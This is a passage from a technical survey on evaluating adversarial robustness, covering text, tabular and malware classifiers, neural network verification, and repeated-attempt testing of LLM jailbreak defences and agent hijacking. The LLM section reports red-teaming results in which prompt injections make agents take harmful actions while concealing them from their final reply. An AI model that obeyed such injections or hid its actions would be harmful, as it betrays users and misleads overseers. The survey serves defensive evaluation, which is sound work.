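where 190 is the number of ways to choose two words. Allowing three changes raises the total to 76,081, which is still practical for many classifiers.

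*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) presents a simple prover that tries every substitution within a fixed limit and returns either a certificate or an adversarial example. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) notes that an exhaustive search also identifies the strongest possible attack. Sets of substitutions too large to search exhaustively need the certification methods used for neural networks.

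The proof applies only to the listed changes. *SAFER* (2020), for example, defines certified robustness using a fixed table of synonyms, so the guarantee does not cover a suitable synonym missing from the table. Including an unsuitable word does less harm. A classifier that gives the original label for every listed variant also does so for the valid ones, so the unsuitable word can only cause a false failure, which a human reader can catch.

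Trying every substitution can prove that none changes a classifier's answer, but some faster searches can't. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) looks for single-word substitutions that change the answer. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 to try. The method tries the most promising ones first and stops after a set number of consecutive failures, on the assumption that the rest would fail too. If it finds no substitution that changes the answer, one of those it didn't try might still do so.

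### What makes a loan application valid

Each row in a table describes something real, such as a patient or a loan application, and many combinations of values are impossible. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four types of rule. A made-up loan application illustrates them:

| Type of rule | Example | Invalid change |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | The lender sets the interest rate | The applicant lowers the rate from 12% to 11% |
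| Range | The amount is between 1,000 and 40,000 | An amount of −50 |
| Feature type | The term is either 36 or 60 months | A term of 41.7 months |
| Relation between features | The amount, rate and term determine the monthly payment | A lower payment with nothing else changed |

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the monthly payment is

10,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻³⁶) = 332.14

An attack that changes only the payment, to 320, produces an impossible loan, which the lender's software might reject before it reaches the model. A valid attack could reduce the amount to 9,500, but it would also have to change the payment to 315.54. Ordinary PGD doesn't account for such relations.

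A change that follows the rules can still make the original label wrong. If the model predicts whether a borrower will repay, someone who would default on a loan of 10,000 might repay one of 9,500. Testers usually assume that the label still applies after a small change, but they can't check this for a loan that nobody took out.

### Gradient steps followed by a genetic search

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) combines two methods. The first, CAPGD, is a version of Auto-PGD that subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule:

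loss − sum of penalties

A penalty is zero if the row obeys the rule and grows the more the row violates it. After each step, CAPGD also recalculates any feature that an equation determines, such as the monthly payment. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random starting point.

CAA then runs a genetic algorithm, MOEVA, on the rows where CAPGD failed. MOEVA repeatedly combines and alters candidate rows, keeping those that do best at fooling the model, staying close to the original and satisfying the rules. Running CAPGD first made CAA up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, because the gradient attack needs less computation.

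Simonetto and colleagues tested it on several datasets, including loans from the company Lending Club. They used an L2 limit of 0.5 and attacked only rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, which here means bad loans. The table gives robust accuracy for five network designs trained normally. CPGD is an older gradient attack that also accounts for the rules.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
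|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

A tester who ran only CPGD would have found no loss of accuracy on any of them.

The gradient attack CAPGD was even less useful on a dataset of botnet traffic with 360 rules, where it did not lower any network's accuracy. The genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero but left RLN's at 94.0% after 100 iterations. RLN's accuracy fell below 40% with 200 iterations and to zero with 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even to the longest search.

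*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adapted two attacks designed for images by adding a step that enforces the rules for valid inputs. This step increased the total time only slightly. Without it, one of the attacks produced invalid values for a categorical feature.

### TabularBench with and without the rules

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the test to more than 200 models and five datasets, covering loans, phishing links, botnet traffic, intensive-care patients and malware. For each model, it compared CAA with an attack that ignores the rules.

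| Dataset and network | No attack | Attack ignoring the rules | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Loans, TabTransformer with adversarial training | 73.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer with adversarial training | 93.9% | 57.8% | 56.7% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 73.1% | 5.3% |

The attack that ignores the rules looks weak partly because the benchmark counts each invalid row as a failed attack and a correct answer by the model, even though many of those rows may have fooled the model. This scoring keeps the measured robust accuracy a valid upper bound, unlike counting invalid texts as successes, but the bound can be far above the true value.

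*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports accuracy only on rows that satisfy the rules. Suppose an attack on 100 correctly classified rows produces 60 invalid rows, 30 valid ones that fool the model and 10 valid ones that don't. TabularBench's method counts the invalid rows as failed attacks and gives a robust accuracy of 70%, while counting only the valid rows gives 10/40, or 25%. The 25% is not an upper bound on robust accuracy for all 100 rows, because the model may be robust on many of the other 60.

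Attacking examples from only one class can also overstate robustness. One adversarially trained TabNet model in the benchmark classified every loan as bad. It scored 100% robust accuracy because the attacks started only from bad loans, but it was right on 20.1% of the whole test set. A report on such a test should also give accuracy on the other class.

All the malware models kept at least 92% accuracy under CAA, and Simonetto and colleagues call them "completely robust". The test doesn't support that claim, because the malware data has 24,222 features and RLN's result on the botnet data shows how misleading 100 iterations of the genetic search can be.

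Testers also disagree about the rules for a feasible change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found no widely accepted guidelines, and definitions ranged from simple limits to detailed rules for a particular field. Even for the Lending Club data, TabularBench reports 9 relations in one place and 10 in another, while *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses 6. That paper proposes an attack whose results come much closer to satisfying those 6 relations than those of existing constrained attacks, including CAPGD. A test report should list the rules and the tolerance for rounding, and testers should check every counted success against them. In finance, *FraudBench* (2026) studies how much the choice of test protocol changes conclusions about robustness.

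### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Many products that use tabular data rely on decision trees rather than neural networks. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, outperformed all five neural network designs on unattacked data in four of TabularBench's five datasets.

A decision tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the loan amount is above 5,000. A set of trees therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and makes the same prediction everywhere inside a box. The minimal adversarial distance is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a wrong prediction.

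In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) study the smallest change to an input that alters a tree-based model's prediction. An optimisation program can find the size of this change exactly, but may take exponential time for a large ensemble. For a single tree, they give a method whose running time is proportional to the tree's size. Their method for ensembles gives a guaranteed lower bound and was hundreds of times faster than the exact one. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) instead uses a logic solver, which either proves that the model is robust or returns a counterexample, and applies it to models with hundreds of trees.

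If such a method ignores the relations between features, its proof of robustness still holds for the valid rows, since they are a subset of those it checked. A counterexample may be an impossible row, so the tester has to check it against the rules.

### Malware in feature space and problem space

A malware detector usually works from a list of features computed from a file, such as the permissions that an Android app requests. A feature-space attack changes the values in this list directly, while a problem-space attack changes the file itself, which must still run and do what its developer intended. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that changes to real programs cannot reach some parts of feature space, so a feature-space attack may find a list that no working program could produce.

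Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, name four constraints on a problem-space attack:

- the changes the attacker is able to make
- the behaviour the program must keep
- how plausible the result looks to a human analyst
- whether the changes survive automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code

A change to a program can also alter features the attacker did not mean to alter, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a detector adds up feature weights and flags an app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0, and adding a feature with a weight of −1.5 would lower its score to −0.5, so the feature-space attack succeeds. But the code that adds this feature also brings in two others, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so the real app scores 0.2 and the detector still flags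 it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. A proof that no allowed list of features evades the detector therefore covers real files too. But a feature-space attack can exist when no problem-space attack does, so accuracy under a feature-space attack is not an upper bound on accuracy against real malware.

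They also built a problem-space attack that adds code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They tested it on an Android detector called DREBIN and a hardened version of it, both linear models, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps. The attack had a 100% success rate against both and usually took a few minutes per app, but this rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed. Counting those crashes as failures would lower the rate.

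Checking that an altered app still works is also difficult. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their attack to preserve the app's behaviour and confirmed that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, but acknowledge that this didn't test every function. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that keeping such apps functional is still "far from being solved" and that earlier tests were incomplete. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered program five times in an isolated environment, because even an undamaged program can behave differently between runs.

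*Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a malicious program, leaving no adversarial example to find. A failed attack doesn't establish this, because a weak attack would also find nothing, and a real program usually has far too many working variants for a tester to try them all.

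## Testing language models and agents over many attempts

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, and a tester can check that answer by comparing it with the correct label. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The tester also needs a judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, to decide whether each response or action was forbidden. Attackers can often try again with almost no effort. An attack success rate for a language model therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts allowed and the judge used.

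### Success per attempt, per scenario and per model

A scenario combines a task with a forbidden outcome, such as an agent that handles email and an attacker who wants it to send out private files. Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt succeeds in scenario i. Testers report three kinds of figure:

- **Success per attempt** is the average of pᵢ over all N scenarios.
- **Success after k attempts** is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, its expected value is (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ], the same formula as for restarts on a classifier.
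- **Success per model** is the share of scenarios that anyone broke during the whole test, or simply whether anyone broke one. It depends on how much effort the attackers put in.

A tester who has recorded enough runs can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts without assuming a formula for how that chance grows with k. Suppose 2 of 100 recorded runs succeeded. The chance that a random sample of 10 different runs misses both successes is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 81%, so the estimated chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is about 19%.

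Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, used this method to test defences against jailbreaks, running each of 100 harmful requests 100 times. On the model Gemma-2-9B, a defence called SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate filter model stopped 95.6%, so the filter let through 22 times as many. But after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker had succeeded at least once on 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under the filter. SAGE asks the model to assess each request before answering, and that safety decision is partly random, so repeating a request can produce a different decision. A filter that always classifies the same text the same way doesn't have this weakness.

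The attempts must also differ from one another. In an early version of their test, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, so all hundred attempts were the same. They recommend counting the distinct responses to check for this.

Some researchers use k differently. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable the attack is. With p = 50% and k = 10, at least one attempt succeeds 99.9% of the time, but all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time.

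### CAISI's hijacking experiments

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo and an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

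CAISI worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model on a random subset of tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then tried them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Tuning the attacks to particular tasks can't explain the rise, because the test tasks were held out. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments. The first figure was low mostly because nobody had designed the existing attacks for this model, as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

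In a second experiment, CAISI looked at five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had a success rate of 57% per attempt, 25 attempts would almost always succeed:

1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ = 99.9999999%

The real figure is much lower because success rates differ between cases. Repeating an attack that works 90% of the time adds little to the average, while an attack that almost never works may still fail after 25 attempts. For the average to stay at 80%, at least one of the five tasks must have included cases with a success rate of about 6% or less per attempt. Using the average p in the formula never underestimates success after k attempts, but it can greatly overestimate it.

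The two averages still leave a lot open. Both of these made-up sets of five tasks match them:

| Success per attempt in each task | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 25 attempts | Average, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, 71%, 71%, 71%, 0% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| 93%, 93%, 92%, 6%, 1% | 57% | 80% | nearly 100% |

An attacker who keeps trying never succeeds at one task in the first set but eventually succeeds at every task in the second. A tester needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart and to see which outcomes are serious. In CAISI's tests, the attack that ran a malicious program had a high success rate, while one that stole and deleted files had a low rate but would do great damage when it worked.

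### The 2026 red-teaming competition

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in hijacking AI agents with several AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

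| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Success per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken, out of 37 | 13 | 37 |

These were the lowest and highest rates per attempt. Participants hijacked every model at least once, which is expected at these rates with thousands of attempts on each model, since even 0.5% of 12,000 attempts is about 60 successes. The share of scenarios broken distinguishes the models better, since participants never broke 24 of the 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5.

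The rate per attempt depends on design choices. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and attempts they didn't submit count as failures. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Requiring concealment also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on its reply. The 16% figure is the relevant one for an assessor who cares only about the action.

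Participants could choose their targets and learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts were neither independent nor evenly spread across targets. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. But this count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it doesn't show how quickly participants succeeded in new ones.

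The success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are not an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are, because more skilled participants could have achieved higher ones. They call their results "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability" because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That knowledge probably did raise the rates above what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

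The team later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed on the model they had fooled before, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A second laboratory therefore can't dismiss a reported success after one failed rerun. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five reruns.

The reruns also show that results depend on which model the test attacks were collected against. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those collected on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A large set of attacks that all worked on another model can therefore have a success rate close to zero on a strong one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points to the same asymmetry and adds that more capable models were not consistently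 more robust.

### How judge errors bias the rates

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the measured rate is

p · s + (1 − p) · f

With s = 80% and f = 1%, a true rate of 20% appears as 16.8%, while a true rate of 0.5% appears as 1.4%, almost three times as high. The same judge can therefore make a weak model and a strong one look closer in robustness than they are.

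Over many attempts, a judge's false alarms usually become a bigger problem than the successes it misses. A scenario counts as broken once the judge flags a single response, so missing some successes may only delay that result, while one false alarm is enough to produce it wrongly. If a model never does anything forbidden and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the model has a 63% chance of appearing broken after 100 attempts.

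*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this problem with human labels. It used 6,642 responses, from five attacks on four open-weight models, that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of them as harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to 1,437, evidently by mistake.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

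Those accuracy figures are probably worse than a judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample contained only responses that the first judge had flagged. That excludes most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. It also excludes any harmful responses the first judge missed, so the study can't measure how many there were.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction can lower the rate too much when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request. At 22% precision, the chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful would be 92% if the judge's errors were independent. The paper therefore advises testers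 to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

The disagreement is partly about what should count as a successful attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried against SAGE succeeded on 67 of 100 requests. When they counted only responses with specific, usable details, it succeeded on 24.

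With agents, a program can often check what happened instead of interpreting text. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 50 simulated environments, including copies of email and payment services. Its judges inspect the state of the environment after each run, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. In these tests, agents built with two common toolkits often carried out the harmful action and then refused the request. A judge that read only the final reply could record such a run as a failed attack.

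### Predicting success after more attempts

Running thousands of attempts on every scenario takes a lot of compute, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method is to measure p, the success rate per attempt, for each request and calculate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This fails for requests with no successes so far, because the measured p is zero and so is the prediction for any k. A request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

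Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how p varies across all the requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that can place many requests close to zero. For large numbers of attempts, this gives a simple rule for going from n attempts to N:

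share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the observed successes. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. A smaller α means that more requests have a p close to zero, so the unbroken share falls more slowly. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the formula is clear.)

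They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the actual rate was 92.6%, and their method predicted 89.4% while the obvious one predicted 77.2%. Which attack has the higher success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate after fifteen.

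The method predicts what the judge will flag, which may differ from what the model does. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other, and Feng and colleagues predicted both to within about a point. If either figure included false alarms, the prediction would have included them too. The fitted α also applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge used to fit it.

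Results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that a good fit at small numbers of attempts isn't always enough. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong prompt injections against the model on a Gray Swan benchmark, shown here with two predictions calculated from them.

| Attempts | Measured | Same p in every scenario | Beta distribution fitted to the first two results |
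|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | about 85% |

Both predictions are too high at 100 attempts, which makes the model look weaker than it was. A likely reason is that in some scenarios almost every attempt fails, which a single smooth curve fitted to one and ten attempts would not capture. A prediction could also be too low, for example if an attacker discovers a new method halfway through.

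### Tests of newer models in 2026

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported such rates for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With additional safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. A single figure for the model would not have shown the difference between the two settings.

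Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better than models from a year earlier, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison with the Opus 4.5 figures. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. How much these low rates prove depends on how far the attackers had adapted to Opus 5, since CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on a model that had also looked strong.

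Attacks succeeded much more often in 2026 tests of complete agents. In the simulated environments built by Chen and colleagues, attacks succeeded just over 25% of the time against the most resistant agent, Claude Code. Against agents built with Google's toolkit, the rate was 55.7% when the attacker planted instructions in the agent's data or tools. The team had developed these attacks on a different agent, so attacks designed for each target might succeed more often. Newer models have appeared since these tests, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

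## What a failed attack is worth as evidence

A single valid adversarial example refutes the claim that a network classifies an input correctly under every allowed change, but a failed attack can't confirm that claim, because it leaves almost all the changes untried. AutoAttack tries only several thousand versions of a CIFAR-10 image, out of as many as 10^3,780. A failed attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have found an adversarial example had one existed.

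### Bayes' rule for null results

That probability is the detection power of the search, d. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 networks and half of them are flawed, meaning that their true robust accuracy is well below the claimed figure. A search with a detection power of 90% exposes 45 of the 50 flawed networks. That leaves 55 null results, 5 of them from flawed networks, so a network that passes has a 9% chance of being flawed. With a detection power of 30%, the search exposes only 15 flawed networks. Of the 85 null results, 35 come from flawed networks, so the chance rises to 41%.

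Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any starting probability:

P(flaw | null result) = P(flaw) · (1 − d) / [P(flaw) · (1 − d) + 1 − P(flaw)]

The formula assumes that the search never reports a flaw that isn't there, which holds if the tester checks every adversarial example.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a null result, d = 30% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
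| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% | 8% |

The bottom row is plausible for a new kind of defence, given how many published defences experts have broken. In that case, the odds that the defence is robust are still nearly even after a good search fails to break it.

Running more attacks helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw, and each of two searches has a 70% chance of finding it if it exists. If their misses are independent, the chance of a flaw falls to 8% after both searches fail. If they always miss the same flaws, the second search adds nothing, and the chance stays at 23%, where it was after the first. PGD, Auto-PGD and FAB all follow gradients, so three null results from them are weaker evidence than three from unrelated methods.

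### Estimating detection power with planted flaws

Testers rarely know d, because they can count the flaws a search found but not the ones it missed. One remedy is to plant flaws and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by altering the network under test:

1. Draw random points around a test image, some well inside the perturbation limit and some exactly at it.
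2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. The points at the limit now get a different label from the original image, so each is an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network, and compare its success rate with that of a random search making about as many tries.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks have broken. Eleven evaluations fell short of the required 95% success rate. In one, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of the images because a programming error let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a planted example every time. On the real defence, the corrected attack lowered robust accuracy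 from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used an attack that pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The altered network makes no mistakes on unchanged images, so the test couldn't reveal this flaw. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, because even random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a sound evaluation but doesn't guarantee one.

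The score also doesn't estimate d for the real network, because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the tester chooses how hard to make them. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search still does much worse. This can expose a weak attack, but it doesn't give a value of d to use in Bayes' rule.

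Planted examples can also be extremely hard to find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen points each and to resist PGD everywhere else. AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. In one network with a perturbation limit of 0.5, the planted examples lay on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified input. This proves that a network can survive a very heavy attack and still have adversarial examples. It doesn't show how likely attacks are to find adversarial examples in ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to hide them.

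A tester can also run the attack on models that experts have already broken. If it breaks 18 of 20, the estimated power is 90%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If the prior chance of a flaw is 50%, the chance after a failed attack is then between 1% and 24%. The power estimate is probably too high, because the models contain only flaws that somebody managed to find, and the developers of an automated attack may have studied those models.

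Neither kind of estimate accounts for unforeseen attacks. Suppose a search finds 90% of flaws of the kinds planted in the trial, but a fifth of real flaws are of a kind nobody has thought to plant, and it finds none of those. It then detects only 72% of real flaws, and the chance of a flaw after a null result is 22% instead of 9%. A trial with known flaws can't show how large the unforeseen share is, or whether there is one.

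### Search error and sampling error

A verifier can sometimes prove that a network is robust on an input, which a failed attack cannot do. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 inputs, and the network fails on 440 of them, either unchanged or under attack. A verifier proves that it is robust on another 480. The remaining 80 have neither an adversarial example nor a proof, so the true robust accuracy on these 1,000 inputs is between 48% and 56%.

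The eight-point gap comes from limits in the attack and the proof method, and the difference between the attack's 56% and the true figure for these 1,000 inputs is search error. There is also sampling error, because the inputs may be easier or harder than the population they came from. If the tester drew them at random, ordinary confidence limits account for this error. The lower 97.5% limit for the certified share is 44.9%, and the upper 97.5% limit for the surviving share is 59.1%. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the interval from 44.9% to 59.1% contains the population's true robust accuracy with at least 95% confidence.

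Testing more inputs reduces only the sampling error. With 10,000 inputs and the same proportions, the interval would be 47.0% to 57.0%, and no number of inputs would make it narrower than 48% to 56%. If the tester instead resolved all 80 open cases and found 520 robust inputs in total, the original sample would give an interval of 48.9% to 55.1%.

Attack results often come with only a sampling margin, such as 56% plus or minus 3 points. This margin doesn't account for search error, which can only make the measured figure too high, so the true figure may be below the 53% that the margin suggests as a minimum.

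### How a proof supplies the lower bound

Bound propagation calculates bounds on the output of each unit in the network that hold for all the allowed inputs. Suppose an input value x can lie between 0.45 and 0.55, one unit computes 3x, another computes 2x, and the score is the first minus the second minus 0.4. The score equals x − 0.4, so it is always at least 0.05 and the label can't change. But the simplest form of bound propagation treats the two units separately. The first is at least 1.35 and the second at most 1.10, so the lower bound on the score is 1.35 − 1.10 − 0.4 = −0.15. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that the label can't change. Better methods keep track of how the units depend on each other.

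Complete verification splits the problem into smaller cases. Cutting the range of x into five equal pieces raises the same simple bound to at least 0.01 on every piece, which proves that the label can't change. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds such a proof or returns an adversarial example. Many verifiers split on whether each ReLU unit is on or off, and 50 undecided units allow up to 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit, and an input stays unresolved if the verifier reaches that limit first.

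Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The tester has to estimate p from a sample. With σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies that all get the same label, p is at least 96.6% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a distance of 0.46. With 10,000 unanimous copies the distance would be 0.80. The certificate covers only the vote, not the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong.

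Developers can also build the network so that its score can't change quickly as the input changes. Dividing the margin by the guaranteed maximum slope then gives a certified distance without sampling or splitting. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. These networks beat earlier ones of this kind by up to 8 points of certified robust accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 limit of 1. The approach works only for networks designed for it, so a tester can't apply it to a finished product with an ordinary architecture.

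### Measured gaps between attacks and proofs

An annual competition provides the best public record of what verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 sets of problems in the main track, up from the 16 listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Two researchers built the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

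These totals make verification look easier than it is for a whole product. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the competition included only 18 questions about it, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

One set of problems came from six networks trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, the set's creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The upper bound below includes both the certified images and those that timed out.

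| Network and L∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
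| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first two rows show why a tester needs both bounds. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy and the wide one has the higher upper bound, so the results don't establish which is more robust. The 2,994 images that timed out across the six networks would take about 35 days to run one after another.

At 8/255 the interval is only about 1.3 points wide, but both ends are low. *CTBENCH (2024)*, a comparison of training methods for certification, also reports a certified accuracy of about 35% at this limit. The top RobustBench network keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same limit. A developer can choose a network with a modest proven accuracy or one with a much higher accuracy that rests on failed attacks. It isn't clear how far a better attack would lower the higher figure.

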